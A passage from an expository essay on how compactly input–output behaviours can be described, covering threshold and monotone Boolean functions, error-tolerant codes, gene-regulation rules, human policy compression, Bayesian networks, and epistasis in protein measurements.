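If a description gives a default output, it must also list the rows that differ from it. Each row number takes 20 bits, so listing ten exceptions takes 200 bits. Their order doesn't matter, and leaving it out saves log₂ 10!, or about 21.8 bits. If the default could be either 0 or 1, the description needs one more bit. A plain list of 20-bit row numbers becomes longer than the table once more than 5 per cent of the rows are exceptions.

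Some rules check the conditions in order of priority. Each condition has one value that decides the output immediately, and if it has the other value, the rule moves on to the next condition. Specifying the order of the 20 conditions takes log₂ 20!, or about 61.1 bits. Each condition then needs one bit for its deciding value and one for the resulting output. If no condition has its deciding value, the output must be the opposite of the one the last condition would have given, because otherwise that condition would make no difference.

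In a weighted vote, each condition that holds adds its own positive or negative weight to a total, and the output is 1 if the total reaches a threshold. The bathroom fan works like this, with +1 for light, +1 for damp air, −1 for an open window and a threshold of 1. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modeled a nerve cell as such a vote.

The weights can be any real numbers, but most changes to them leave the table as it was. We can treat the twenty weights and the threshold as a point in a 21-dimensional space. For each row, the points at which the total exactly equals the threshold form a flat boundary, and the output in that row changes only when the point crosses it. The 2^20 boundaries cut the space into regions, and all the points in a region give the same table. For n conditions, the number of regions is at most

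2 × [C(2^n − 1, 0) + C(2^n − 1, 1) + … + C(2^n − 1, n)].

For two conditions this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. No vote can produce the other two of the sixteen behaviours, "exactly one holds" and its opposite. For twenty conditions the last term dominates. It is about 2^400/20!, which lowers the rough figure of 400 bits to 340.

Mathematicians have known this upper limit since the 1960s, but not how close it was to the true number. Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, proved that the relative difference shrinks faster than 1/n^99 as n grows. Xie also showed that the average number of rows needed to distinguish one weighted vote from all others approaches 2n and never exceeds it. For twenty conditions, an average of at most 40 well-chosen rows out of a million are therefore enough. But 40 rows labelled with their inputs take 840 bits, more than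 twice the length of the shortest numbering.

These bit counts assume that the reader knows which of the six restrictions holds. Naming it would take three more bits. The savings also overlap when several restrictions hold at once. For example, if only three conditions matter and the output is a weighted vote of them, the description shrinks only from 19 bits to 17, because 104 of the 256 possible tables for three conditions are already weighted votes.

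### Why monotone behaviours need so many bits

A behaviour is *monotone* if turning a condition on never turns the output off. The bathroom fan would be monotone if its third sensor reported a shut window instead of an open one. Only 20 of the 256 behaviours with three conditions are monotone, so five bits can name any of them. But with twenty conditions, naming any monotone behaviour still takes more than a sixth as many bits as the full table.

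The rows in which exactly ten conditions hold account for nearly all of this. Turning on more conditions in such a row always gives a row with more than ten, so monotonicity places no restriction on these rows relative to each other. If we put 0 in every row with fewer than ten conditions and 1 in every row with more than ten, we can fill the rows with exactly ten in any way and the result is monotone. There are C(20,10) = 184,756 such rows, and each holds one bit that can be chosen freely.

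The restriction applies only to pairs of rows in which one row has every "yes" of the other and at least one more. In a table with twenty conditions, about 0.6 per cent of pairs are of this kind.

*Asymptotic enumeration via graph containers and entropy* (2025) gives the argument about the middle rows for any n and credits the matching upper limit to Daniel Kleitman. He proved in 1969 that all the other rows together add a negligible share of bits as n grows. A few years later, according to *Dedekind's problem in the hypergrid* (2023), Aleksei Korshunov found a formula for the number of monotone behaviours itself. For twenty conditions, the formula gives only about 240 bits more than the middle rows alone.

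The middle rows make up roughly √(2/(πn)) of a table with n conditions. This share shrinks slowly, from 17.6 per cent for twenty conditions to 8 per cent for a hundred, so each new condition still nearly doubles the number of middle rows.

Monotone behaviours are difficult to count exactly. Richard Dedekind posed the problem in 1897, and the number is known only for up to nine conditions. In *Finite-n Estimate of Dedekind Numbers by Layer-Ratio Monte Carlo*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe how two independent projects, one using specialised supercomputing hardware, found the value for nine conditions more than three decades after the value for eight was found. The number has 42 digits, so identifying one monotone behaviour with nine conditions takes 138 bits, compared with 512 for the full table. For ten conditions, Chen and colleagues used random sampling to estimate the number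 at about 8.936 × 10^78, so identifying one behaviour would take 263 bits instead of 1,024.

The number of gates follows the same pattern. According to Jukna, the hardest monotone behaviours need about C(n, n/2)/n gates, which is the number of middle rows divided by n. Alexander Andreev showed that AND and OR gates alone are enough to reach this number. NOT gates therefore barely reduce the number of gates for these behaviours, although they help greatly with Rao's pairing problem.

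### Smooth responses to measured inputs

Monotonicity restricts which way the output can change as an input increases. For measured inputs such as temperature, smoothness is often a more useful restriction. It means that similar inputs lead to similar outputs.

Suppose every gauge reads from 0 to 1 and an output error of ε is acceptable. If we know only a limit on the slope, we need steps of about ε on each gauge, so d gauges take (1/ε)^d cells, as in the complete table of rounded readings.

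If there is also a limit on how quickly the slope can change, we can store a tilted plane in each cell instead of a single value. The plane's error in a cell of width h is at most about h², so h can be as large as √ε. For an error of one per cent, each gauge then needs ten steps instead of a hundred. More generally, a behaviour has smoothness s if its derivatives up to order s stay within fixed bounds. A polynomial in each cell then has an error of about h^s, and (1/ε)^(d/s) cells are enough.

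| Gauges | Cells, s = 1 | Cells, s = 2 | Cells, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^6 | 10^3 | about 32 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 10^10 | 10^5 |
| 20 | 10^40 | 10^20 | 10^10 |

These numbers are for an error of one per cent and leave out constant factors, which can be large. With ten gauges, each cell holds 11 coefficients when s is 2 and 286 when s is 4.

Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov proved in 1959 that no description can be shorter, apart from such factors. Their lower limit comes from counting free choices, much like the one for monotone behaviours. In each cell we can add a bump to the output or leave it out, and the behaviour remains smooth either way if the bump is only about ε high, so each cell contributes a free bit. Smoothness divides the exponent by s, but for any fixed s the description still grows exponentially with the number of gauges.

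### Allowing some rows to be wrong

Yes/no conditions have no nearby values to interpolate between, but we can still accept a description that gets some rows wrong. One description then covers many behaviours.

If one wrong row in the bathroom fan's table is acceptable, each table can stand for itself and for the eight tables that differ from it in one row. Since 256/9 is more than 28, we need at least 29 tables to cover all 256 behaviours, and naming one of 29 takes five bits.

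Five bits are enough with a code devised by Richard Hamming. The code consists of 16 seven-bit strings, chosen so that every seven-bit string differs from one of them in at most one place. Four bits identify which of the 16 is nearest to the outputs in the first seven rows, and a fifth bit gives the output in the last row.

For a table with 2^n rows of which a fraction ε may be wrong, each description covers about 2^(H(ε)·2^n) behaviours. Here H is the *binary entropy*:

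H(ε) = ε·log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε)·log₂(1/(1 − ε))

A typical behaviour needs about 2^n·(1 − H(ε)) bits, which follows from dividing the total number of behaviours by the number that each description covers. Shannon proved that suitable codes come close to this limit.

| Rows that may be wrong | Saving | Bits for 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | about 964,000 |
| 10% | 47% | about 557,000 |
| 25% | 81% | about 198,000 |
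| 40% | 97% | about 30,000 |

Accepting errors in 10 per cent of the rows saves far more than 10 per cent of the description's length, because the writer can choose which rows to get wrong. The saving equals the number of bits needed to list the errors, so correcting the description later adds back all the bits saved. Without that list, a user can't tell which rows are wrong.

For any fixed error rate below one half, each additional condition still doubles the length of the description needed. At an error rate of one half, the description is worthless, because always giving the table's more common output is right in at least half of the rows.

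### Inputs that never occur

If an input never occurs, the output in its row makes no difference. Leaving out a tenth of the rows for this reason saves only a tenth of the table, much less than accepting errors in a tenth of the rows would save. But the share of inputs that never occur can be close to 100 per cent, and then the length of the description depends on the number of inputs that do occur.

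The black-and-white picture of 18 by 18 dots has 324 conditions. If only a thousand different pictures ever appear, and the reader knows which ones, a thousand bits are enough to specify the device's correct one-bit output for each.

The description needs only slightly more bits if the reader doesn't know which thousand pictures matter. The writer and reader can agree on a numbered list of tables filled in by tossing coins. Each table has one chance in 2^1000 of being right for all thousand pictures. A list of 2^1018 tables will almost certainly include a suitable one for every possible set of a thousand pictures and outputs, so the writer can identify the table with a 1,018-bit number.

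Nobody could make such a list, but circuits can also be smaller when some rows don't matter. Jukna reports that if only N rows matter, about N/log₂ N gates are enough, plus a number proportional to n. One step in the proof reduces the input to a short summary. Each bit of the summary records whether an odd number of the dots in some group are black. If we choose the groups at random, two different pictures get the same bit half the time, so twenty groups give them the same summary with probability 2^−20. A thousand pictures make 499,500 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with the same summary is below one half. Some choice of twenty groups must therefore give all thousand pictures different summaries, and the rest of the circuit handles only 20 conditions instead of 324.

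This circuit also gives an output for any picture that nobody listed. Such a picture has about one chance in a thousand of sharing its summary with a listed picture, and then it gets the same output, however different the two look. Otherwise, its output depends on how the builder happened to save gates. With the coin-toss tables, the output for an unlisted picture is another coin toss.

The description would have to be far longer if the device also had to signal that a picture isn't on the list. It would have to identify the thousand pictures among all 2^324, which takes about 315,000 bits, over three hundred times as many as the outputs take. A description that covers only the inputs that occur is shorter because it allows any output for the rest.

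In robots, the body and its surroundings determine which inputs occur. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2014) studies how small a robot's controller can be while still producing every behaviour possible for a given body in a given environment. The controllers are networks that turn sensor readings into probabilities for motor commands. A network that can produce every mapping from readings to commands needs exponentially many adjustable parameters.

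Many combinations of sensor readings never arise on a real body, and different commands can lead to the same movement. Montúfar and colleagues count controllers as equivalent if they make the body move in the same way, so a much smaller network is enough. In experiments with a six-legged walking machine, the smallest network that worked was about the size their theory gave as sufficient. The saving depends on the body and surroundings as well as the controller. With longer legs or on different ground, other readings may occur, and the small controller may have no suitable response.

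### Rules that switch genes on and off

Biologists often model a cell's control system as a network of genes that are either on or off. Each gene has a rule that determines its next value from the current values of its *regulators*, the genes and other factors that affect it. Each rule is a small complete table, so we can check which of the restrictions it satisfies.

Kadelka, Butrie and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles*, searched more than 30 million abstracts for models of this kind. They excluded near-duplicates and models whose rules came from an algorithm instead of an expert. The remaining 122 models had between 3 and 302 genes each and 5,112 rules in total.

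The largest saving comes from the fact that few genes affect any given gene. In the average model, a gene had 2.56 regulators. An unrestricted table for a network of 42 genes, about the average size, would take 42 × 2^42 bits, or roughly 23 terabytes. If each gene depends on three others, it needs only 22 bits, with 14 to identify the three regulators and 8 for its table. The whole network then takes 924 bits.

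Some regulators in the published rules had no effect. The rule "(X and Y) or X", for example, is just X. Kadelka and colleagues found 215 such regulators among 12,514, and one rule with twelve inputs always gave 0.

The survey's main result concerns rules in which a single input can determine the output on its own. Biologists call such a rule *canalizing*, after Conrad Waddington's term for the stability of embryonic development. A rule that consists entirely of a ranking like the one in the price list is *nested canalizing*. In a typical case, either of two proteins, X and Y, can switch on a gene unless a repressor Z is present. Z ranks first because its presence alone keeps the gene off. The bathroom fan's rule isn't canalizing, because no single sensor reading determines whether the fan runs.

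Kadelka and colleagues could test 5,110 rules, and 4,827 of them, about 94 per cent, were nested canalizing. Such rules quickly become rare among all possible rules as the number of inputs grows. They make up 736 of the 65,536 possible rules with four inputs, and 10,624 of about 4.3 billion with five.

Most of the rules are short, which makes the overall percentage less striking. Any formula that joins up to three regulators with "and", "or" and "not", and mentions each once, is nested canalizing, so experts who write short formulas will produce such rules almost automatically. The rules with many inputs are better evidence, and most of these also had several inputs that could settle the output in turn. Even among rules with three to six inputs where no single input could settle the output, a small group of inputs could do so more often than in random rules.

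Other restrictions from the list also appeared in the survey. About 97 per cent of regulators either always promoted or always inhibited their target, and fewer than one per cent switched between the two. Many rules contained regulators with interchangeable effects, a partial version of the restriction that only the number of "yes" conditions matters. *Canalization reduces the nonlinearity of regulation in biological networks* (Kadelka and Murrugarra, 2024) also reports that published rules are more biased than random ones. Each rule's outputs are mostly 0 or mostly 1, so it resembles a default with exceptions.

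The models may exaggerate these regularities. Three quarters of them describe animals, and experts chose every rule. Kadelka (2026), in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, warns that researchers may prefer to publish models with interesting properties such as canalization. Some assume nested canalization so that they can infer a network more easily from scarce data. The 2024 survey left out models that consisted only of inferred rules, but it couldn't remove the influence of the experts' expectations.

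### How far people simplify

People also have to map situations to actions, and several experiments have measured how much people simplify the mapping. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) tested 200 people online. On each trial, a participant saw one of three pictures, pressed one of three keys and learned whether the choice earned a reward. There are only 27 ways to assign one key to each picture, so a complete table of the correct responses takes five bits.

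The experimenters measured each person's *policy complexity*:

I = Σ P(s) · Σ π(a|s) · log₂(π(a|s)/P(a))

The first sum runs over situations s and the second over actions a. P(s) is how often situation s occurs, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and P(a) is how often action a occurs overall. With three equally common pictures, policy complexity is 1.58 bits if each picture has its own key, 0.92 bits if two pictures share a key, and zero if the person presses the same key every time.

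Policy complexity, the amount of information an action gives on average about the situation, is different from description length. A device with a million situations and two actions has a policy complexity of at most one bit, but its table may take a million bits.

If a person's policy complexity has an upper limit, the policy that earns the most reward has the form

π(a|s) ∝ P(a) · exp(β·Q(s,a)),

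where Q(s,a) is the expected reward and β is larger when the limit is higher. This comes from rate-distortion theory, the same part of information theory that gives the price of a table with some wrong rows. The factor P(a) leads to a testable prediction. People should lean towards keys that they often use, even in situations where another key is equally good. Standard models of learning from reward lack this factor and predict no such preference.

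In the first task, one picture appeared in 60 per cent of the trials. When participants saw one of the other two pictures and pressed a wrong key, they tended to press the correct key for the common picture. The effect was small, at 0.25 standard deviations of the differences between individuals for one picture and 0.15 for the other.

In the second task, one key was always right for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second key that was always right. For those two pictures, participants preferred the shared key to the alternative (effects of 0.31 and 0.34). Pressing only the shared key would have earned every reward with a policy complexity of zero, but participants' average complexity was only slightly lower than in a version where each picture had its own key (an effect of 0.20).

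Time pressure had a larger effect. In the third task, two pictures had the same best key, and the experimenters cut the response time limit from two seconds to one. Policy complexity fell by 0.50 standard deviations and average reward by 0.49. Participants also wrongly pressed the shared key more often for the third picture.

The three tasks support the idea that people save effort by relying on their common actions, but they used only three pictures, so they can't show how people cope with large tables. Lai and Gershman also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 40 people learned picture sets of different sizes. The preference for common actions appeared at every size and grew slightly with the number of pictures, though not steadily.

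Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, gave participants six pictures and seven keys. Each picture had its own best key, and the seventh key always gave a small reward. Participants had two seconds, one second or half a second to respond. With less time, their policies became simpler. They used fewer different keys and pressed the seventh key more often, in effect falling back on a default and keeping fewer exceptions.

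Some simple policies were not useful. Thirteen participants earned less than they would have by always pressing the safe key. They used six or seven keys, but their choices depended little on the picture on the screen.

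## Behaviours whose conditions act separately or in small groups

A behaviour can depend on every condition and still have a short description, as long as each condition acts alone or with only a few others. Philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with belief. Someone who weighs evidence also maps inputs to outputs, where the conditions are the pieces of evidence and the output is a degree of belief.

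In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued that people can't revise their beliefs by *conditionalization*, the method probability theory recommends. Under this method, a person who learns E should set the new probability of a claim A to the old probability of "A and E" divided by the old probability of E. To be ready for every combination of n pieces of evidence, a person must therefore already have probabilities for all the combinations, and their number grows exponentially with n. Harman called this a combinatorial explosion and concluded that belief is mostly all-or-nothing, not a matter of degree.

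Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, quantified the objection using 300 propositions, which he considered far too few for many real problems. Each of the 2^300 combinations of true and false needs its own probability. These probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the rest, which leaves 2^300 − 1, or about 2 × 10^90, numbers to specify.

Knowing the probability of each proposition doesn't help much in working out the probability of a combination. If P has probability 0.7 and Q has 0.6, the probability that both are true can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Pollock asked how people can use probabilities so successfully when they can store only a tiny fraction of them, and called this the problem of sparse probability knowledge.

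### Bayesian networks

The usual reply relies on *Bayesian networks*, which Judea Pearl presented at length in a 1988 book. We can write any set of probabilities for n yes/no variables as a product:

P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1) · P(x2 | x1) · … · P(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

This factoring alone does not reduce how many numbers are needed. The factor for the i-th variable needs one number for every combination of values of the earlier variables, so the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1, the same as before.

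The saving comes from variables that depend directly on only a few earlier ones, called their *parents*. Once we know the parents' values, the other earlier variables make no difference, so we can drop them from the factor. A variable with at most k parents needs at most 2^k numbers, so n variables need at most n·2^k. For 20 variables with up to three parents each, that is at most 160 numbers, compared with 1,048,575 for the full set. (The exact maximum is 143, because the first three variables have fewer than three earlier ones to depend on.) A twenty-first variable adds at most eight numbers.

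In *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, Millgram (1991) used such networks to answer Harman. In his example of a newspaper from the corner shop, his beliefs about the shop affect his beliefs about East Asian politics only through his belief that the paper is a genuine copy of *The New York Times*. Once he has fixed the probability that it is genuine, he can ignore the shop when he thinks about politics.

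The reply shows that Harman's conclusion doesn't follow, because someone whose beliefs have few direct connections could hold degrees of belief without storing exponentially many numbers. Millgram accepts that Harman would be right about a person whose beliefs all bore directly on one another. He thinks human beliefs are not usually like this, which is plausible, but he gives no evidence of how many direct connections a typical belief has.

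A small network can also be slow to use. Millgram points out that in a tree-shaped network, the time needed to take in new evidence is proportional to the longest path. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing the updated probabilities is NP-hard for networks in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Networks with few connections therefore avoid Harman's difficulty about memory, but only some of them avoid his difficulty about computing time.

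### Pollock's greasy blocks

Pollock didn't think Bayesian networks solved the problem, and offered a counterexample. A table holds 300 numbered blocks, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Each push costs 2 dollars, and a successful removal earns 100. Half the blocks are greasy. The arm always removes a dry block but removes a greasy one one time in ten. The player has 300 turns and can pay a dollar between turns to look at the table.

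Most people quickly see that the best plan is to push every button once and never look. A first push earns an average of $53 after costs, while a second push of the same button without looking earns only $2.50. But according to Pollock, most of the AI planning programs he surveyed couldn't represent the problem. For every set K of blocks that might be on the table, and every block i in K, there is a probability that block i is still there after its button is pushed. That makes 300 × 2^299 probabilities. Pollock held that none of them follows from the others, so a network would have to store them all and would be impossibly large.

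The network becomes small once it has a variable for each block's greasiness. Whether a block is on the table after a turn then depends on whether it was there before, whether it is greasy, and whether the player pushed its button, which gives a table of eight rows. Six of them are trivial, because a removed block stays off the table and a block whose button nobody pushes stays on it. The other two contain the arm's success rates with dry and greasy blocks. Writing out all eight rows separately for every block and every turn takes only about 720,000 numbers. Since all blocks and turns follow the same rule, three numbers are enough: a 0.5 chance of grease, and success rates of 1 and 0.1.

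Pollock's probabilities follow from these three numbers. On a first push, the block stays if it is greasy and the arm fails, which has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for every block and every set K. If the block stays, it must be greasy, so it stays on the next push with probability 0.9.

This assumes that each block is greasy independently of the others. If exactly 150 of the 300 blocks are greasy, each greasy block makes the others slightly less likely to be greasy, but a running count of the greasy blocks is enough to account for this. When c of the first i blocks are greasy, the next one is greasy with probability (150 − c)/(300 − i).

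Pollock later remarks that a few general probabilities completely describe the problem. But they don't imply independence, so we still need a reason to assume it. In another of his examples, a fictional make of car has defective door locks in 30 per cent of the cars that have power locks and come from a certain factory, and in 1 per cent of the others. The factory makes 33 per cent of the cars, and 85 per cent of all the cars have power locks. If having power locks is independent of coming from that factory, 28 per cent of the cars have both features, and about 9 per cent have defective locks. Without that assumption, the share with defective locks could be anywhere from about 6 to 11 per cent.

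His own answer was a rule for combining evidence. Suppose that a claim has probability a to begin with, r given one piece of evidence and s given another. In Pollock's *Joint Probabilities*, the estimate given both is

Y = r·s·(1 − a) / (a·(1 − r − s) + r·s).

If a tenth of patients have a disease, and a positive result on either of two tests raises the probability to 0.5, then two positive results raise it to 0.9. Each positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine, so one changes them from 1:9 to 1:1 and two change them to 9:1. A Bayesian network in which the disease is the only parent of each test gives the same answer. With 20 tests, such a network needs 41 numbers to cover more than a million combinations of results.

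Pollock justified the rule by counting. Of all the ways to make up a large population with the given proportions, nearly all have a joint probability close to Y. But real tests aren't a random choice from all the possible ones. Two tests on the same contaminated blood sample can go wrong together, and then the rule makes the doctor too confident. Pollock accepted that the estimate can fail, and meant it only as a reasonable default when there is no other information.

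### Splitting a table into separate and joint effects

When the output is a number, we can test directly whether conditions act separately. Let each condition x_i be 0 or 1. Any table can then be written as

F = a + Σ a_i·x_i + Σ a_ij·x_i·x_j + Σ a_ijk·x_i·x_j·x_k + …

The first term is the output when every condition is off. Each a_i is the effect of turning on one condition alone. Each a_ij is the *interaction* of a pair, the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The later terms correct for groups of three or more.

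For the bathroom fan, with L for light, D for damp air and W for an open window, this gives

fan = L + D − L·D − L·W − D·W + 2·L·D·W.

Either light or damp air is enough to turn the fan on. With both, L + D would be 2, so the term −L·D brings the total back to 1.

The full expansion for n conditions has 2^n terms, one for every group of conditions, including the empty group. It always fits the table exactly, but it is shorter than the table only if some terms are zero. Stopping the expansion early shortens the description by leaving out the terms for larger groups.

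| Largest group included | Terms, 20 conditions | Terms, 21 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Single conditions | 21 | 22 |
| Pairs | 211 | 232 |
| Groups of three | 1,351 | 1,562 |
| Groups of four | 6,196 | 7,547 |
| All groups | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 |

If each number takes 16 bits, a description that stops at pairs takes 3,376 bits for twenty conditions, while the table takes nearly 17 million.

The individual terms depend on the starting point. We can start from the average of all rows instead of the row with everything off, and define each effect as a departure from that average. The fan runs in half of all rows. It runs in 75 per cent of the rows with the light on, 75 per cent of those with damp air, and 25 per cent of those with an open window. The pair interactions, which were all −1 in the first version, are now zero. The single effects account for three quarters of the variation in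 the output, and the three-way interaction accounts for the rest.

The Walsh–Hadamard transform calculates these average-based terms directly from a complete table, and Faure, Lehner and colleagues (2024), in *An extension of the Walsh-Hadamard transform to calculate and model epistasis*, adapted it to tables of other shapes. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, show that for yes/no conditions, both expansions give the same output in every row if we stop them at the same group size and choose the terms that minimise the squared error. The starting point can still affect how many terms are zero, and therefore how many we have to store.

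### How the scale creates and removes interactions

The weighted vote behind the fan's output, L + D − W, has only single effects and no interactions. The fan runs when this total reaches 1, and the interactions arise when that threshold turns the total into a 0 or a 1.

The same thing happens in proteins, for which experimenters have filled in large parts of many tables. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, and a mutation replaces the amino acid at one site. The sites are the input conditions, and the output is a measured property, such as how much of the protein is correctly folded or how tightly it binds to a target. Biologists call interactions between mutations *epistasis*.

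In the simplest model, a protein molecule is either folded or unfolded, and the folded share is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−s)),

where s is the energy advantage of the folded state, measured in units of thermal energy. *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1* applies this model to an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics, and treats the effects of mutations as adding up in s.

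Suppose that s is 3 in the original protein and that each of three mutations lowers it by 2, whatever the others do.

| Mutations | s | Folded share | Share if the first mutation's effect were repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 95.3% | |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | |
| 2 | −1 | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| 3 | −3 | 4.7% | 28.8% |

If we write the folded share as a sum of effects relative to the original protein, each mutation has an effect of −0.22, each pair an interaction of −0.24, and the three together an interaction of +0.48. The three-way interaction is the largest of these terms, even though no mutation changes another's effect on the energy. The curve that relates energy to the folded share is the same one that turns log-odds into probabilities. The effects of the disease tests also add up in the log-odds but seem to interact in the probability.

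In *Epistasis*, Jaeger, Fitzgerald and Harms (2026) conclude that biochemists should treat an interaction as the error of a model in which effects add up. Such an interaction means that the model is wrong, but not necessarily that the mutations affect each other physically. They illustrate this with an invented protein that switches on a gene in response to a chemical signal. Each mutation changes the protein's sensitivity by some factor and its maximum output by some amount. These changes combine without interactions, but the gene's output still shows a three-way interaction.

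With N mutations, this model needs 2(N + 1) numbers and the full expansion needs 2^N. For three mutations both need eight, so the model's perfect fit to eight outputs is no evidence that it is right. For twenty mutations the model needs 42 and the expansion needs more than a million. The model also covers any signal strength with the same numbers, while the expansion needs a new set for each strength.

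A change of scale can't remove every interaction. If the output always rises with the underlying total, a mutation that raises the output must also raise the total. A mutation that raises the output in one protein and lowers it in another therefore can't have a fixed effect on any such total. The rule "exactly one of two conditions holds" has the same pattern, because meeting one condition raises or lowers the output depending on the other, so no weighted vote can produce it.

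### What the protein measurements show

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reanalysed 20 sets of measurements on antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and others. In each set, between 3 and 16 sites in the protein varied, giving 32 to 160,000 possible variants, of which the experimenters had measured at least 40 per cent. Park and colleagues fitted expansions to part of each set and predicted the rest, once on the measured scale and once with an S-shaped curve between the sum of effects and the measurement. The curve adds only two numbers, its lowest and highest values.

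They measured accuracy by the share of variance explained, which is 100 per cent if every prediction is right and zero if the predictions are no better than always giving the average.

| Effects included | Median variance explained, measured scale | Median variance explained, with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 59% | 91% |
| Single and pairs | 87% | 96% |
| Up to groups of three | 95% | 98% |

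With pairs and the curve, the worst of the 20 sets reached 92 per cent. At 96 per cent, a typical error is about a fifth of the standard deviation among variants. Errors of more than a fifth of the full range of measurements were rare. Six sets had none, and in the others they affected between 0.02 and 2 per cent of variants.

In all but one protein, just 6 to 44 of the terms were enough to explain 90 per cent of the variance. The exception was a protein whose sites the experimenters had chosen because they interact. Park and colleagues extrapolate that about 10,000 terms would be enough for 100 sites with two options each, whose complete table would have about 10^30 rows. The estimate of 10,000 is very uncertain because it comes from raising the number of rows to the power of 0.11 ± 0.07. Changing only the exponent within that margin gives anything from fewer than a hundred terms to more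 than a million.

Each of these tables is a small part of a much larger one, because the experimenters kept most of each protein constant. Park and colleagues note that this probably preserved the protein's overall shape, and that interactions among many sites might appear in a set of variants that differ in shape.

Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024), in *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, studied variants that differed more from the original protein. They worked with part of a human signalling protein called GRB2. About 98 per cent of variants with five random mutations are likely to unfold, so the team used an earlier model with only single-mutation effects to choose 34 mutations that should leave the protein folded even in combination. These mutations can be combined to make 2^34, or about 17 billion, variants. The team put a sample of them into yeast cells whose growth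 depended on the amount of folded protein, and obtained measurements for 129,320.

A model with only single effects, added on the energy scale, explained 63 per cent of the variance. Adding all 561 pair interactions raised this to 72 per cent. The model then had 596 numbers, compared with 17 billion in the complete table. Correlations between repeated measurements were above 0.91, so noise probably accounts for no more than about a third of the unexplained 28 per cent. The strongest pair interactions were mostly between nearby sites. In 15 of the top 20, the two sites were less than 8 ångströms apart, a few times the length of a chemical bond.

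Smaller tables gave better results, as the team's four experiments show.

| Protein and mutations | Possible variants | Variants measured | Effects included | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRB2, 34 chosen mutations | about 17 billion | 129,320 | single and pairs | 72% |
| GRB2, every amino acid at 4 sites | 160,000 | 138,157 | single and pairs | 93% |
| GRB2, 15 chosen mutations | 32,768 | 31,936 | single | 93% |
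| SRC, a larger protein, 15 chosen mutations | 32,768 | 31,557 | single and pairs | 87% |

Faure and colleagues think the weaker result for 34 mutations may mean that larger groups of mutations matter more as proteins become less alike. The Wellcome Sanger Institute, where some of the team work, notes that the study did not capture interactions of three or more mutations. The choice of mutations may also have favoured a simple result, because the team relied on a model without interactions to choose them and avoided those likely to damage the protein.

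In the table with 15 mutations in GRB2, single effects on the energy scale explained 93 per cent of the variance with 16 numbers, while single effects on the measured scale explained 87 per cent. To explain as much on the measured scale, a description also had to include the effects of pairs and groups of three, for a total of 576 numbers.

### The dispute over larger groups

Dupic and colleagues, who had produced several of the 20 sets of measurements, rejected the conclusion in an early version of Park and colleagues' paper. They agreed that single effects and pairs can explain nearly all the variance in some proteins. But variance is an average over the whole table, and larger groups can have substantial effects that barely change it. For one antibody that binds to influenza, an expansion that included groups of up to five gave the best predictions for variants left out of the fit.

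Such effects matter for working out how a protein could have evolved. Mutations usually arise one at a time, and a route is open only if the protein still works after each step. Five mutations can arise in 120 orders, and each variant with two mutations lies on 12 of these routes, so one wrong prediction about such a variant can open or close a tenth of them. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *High-order epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories*, removed the interactions of three or more mutations from measured tables of this size. These interactions had contributed little to the variance, but removing them greatly changed which routes were available and how probable each one was.

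Researchers also disagreed about the S-shaped curve. Dupic and colleagues simulated a protein with twelve sites, four pair interactions and no curve. When they fitted only single effects, the errors looked like the effect of a curve, so adding one would have hidden real interactions. In other simulations by Park and colleagues, their method correctly attributed the variance to groups of three, or did not use the curve when there was none. It is unclear from these simulations which case real proteins resemble. Dupic and colleagues recommend measuring the instrument's own curve wherever possible.

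The two groups disagree most about variants that don't work at all. In one set of 65,536 antibody variants, 99.9 per cent bound their target too weakly to measure. The effects of single mutations explained 1 per cent of the variance on the measured scale and 97 per cent when the curve was included. Park and colleagues think every helpful mutation strengthens binding a little, but the instrument can't detect this until several are present. Dupic and colleagues think such mutations may do nothing alone and work only in combination, which would be a real interaction among many sites. Measurements below the instrument's limit can't show which explanation is right.

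The length of the description doesn't depend on which of them is right. Either way, ten single effects and a curve reproduce 90 per cent of the variance in that table, though Park and colleagues needed about 16,000 measurements to find them.

The best evidence that the curve reflects something real comes from predictions far outside the data used for fitting. Faure and colleagues fitted two models to GRB2 variants with only one or two mutations, then predicted the variants in their large experiment, 94 per cent of which had at least 13 mutations. The model using single effects on the energy scale explained 50 per cent of the variance, compared with 32 per cent for the model using the measured scale. When they fitted both models to the large experiment, the models explained almost the same share of the variance, 63 and 62 per cent.

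Results for other proteins are mixed. Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019), in *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, measured all 8,192 combinations of 13 mutations in a fluorescent protein. They found many interactions among large groups of mutations, but these were a tiny fraction of the possible ones. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* reports that single and pairwise effects explain almost all the variation in a protein that controls genes. However, a large share of the possible terms matter, so the description is longer.

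A description that stops at pairs can still be long when every site can hold any of the 20 amino acids. *How far can you go?*, a review of attempts to predict enzyme activity, estimates that a protein of 300 amino acids has about 18 million pair terms. The complete table would have about 2 × 10^390 rows. The review argues that pair terms can also approximate the effects of groups of three reasonably well.

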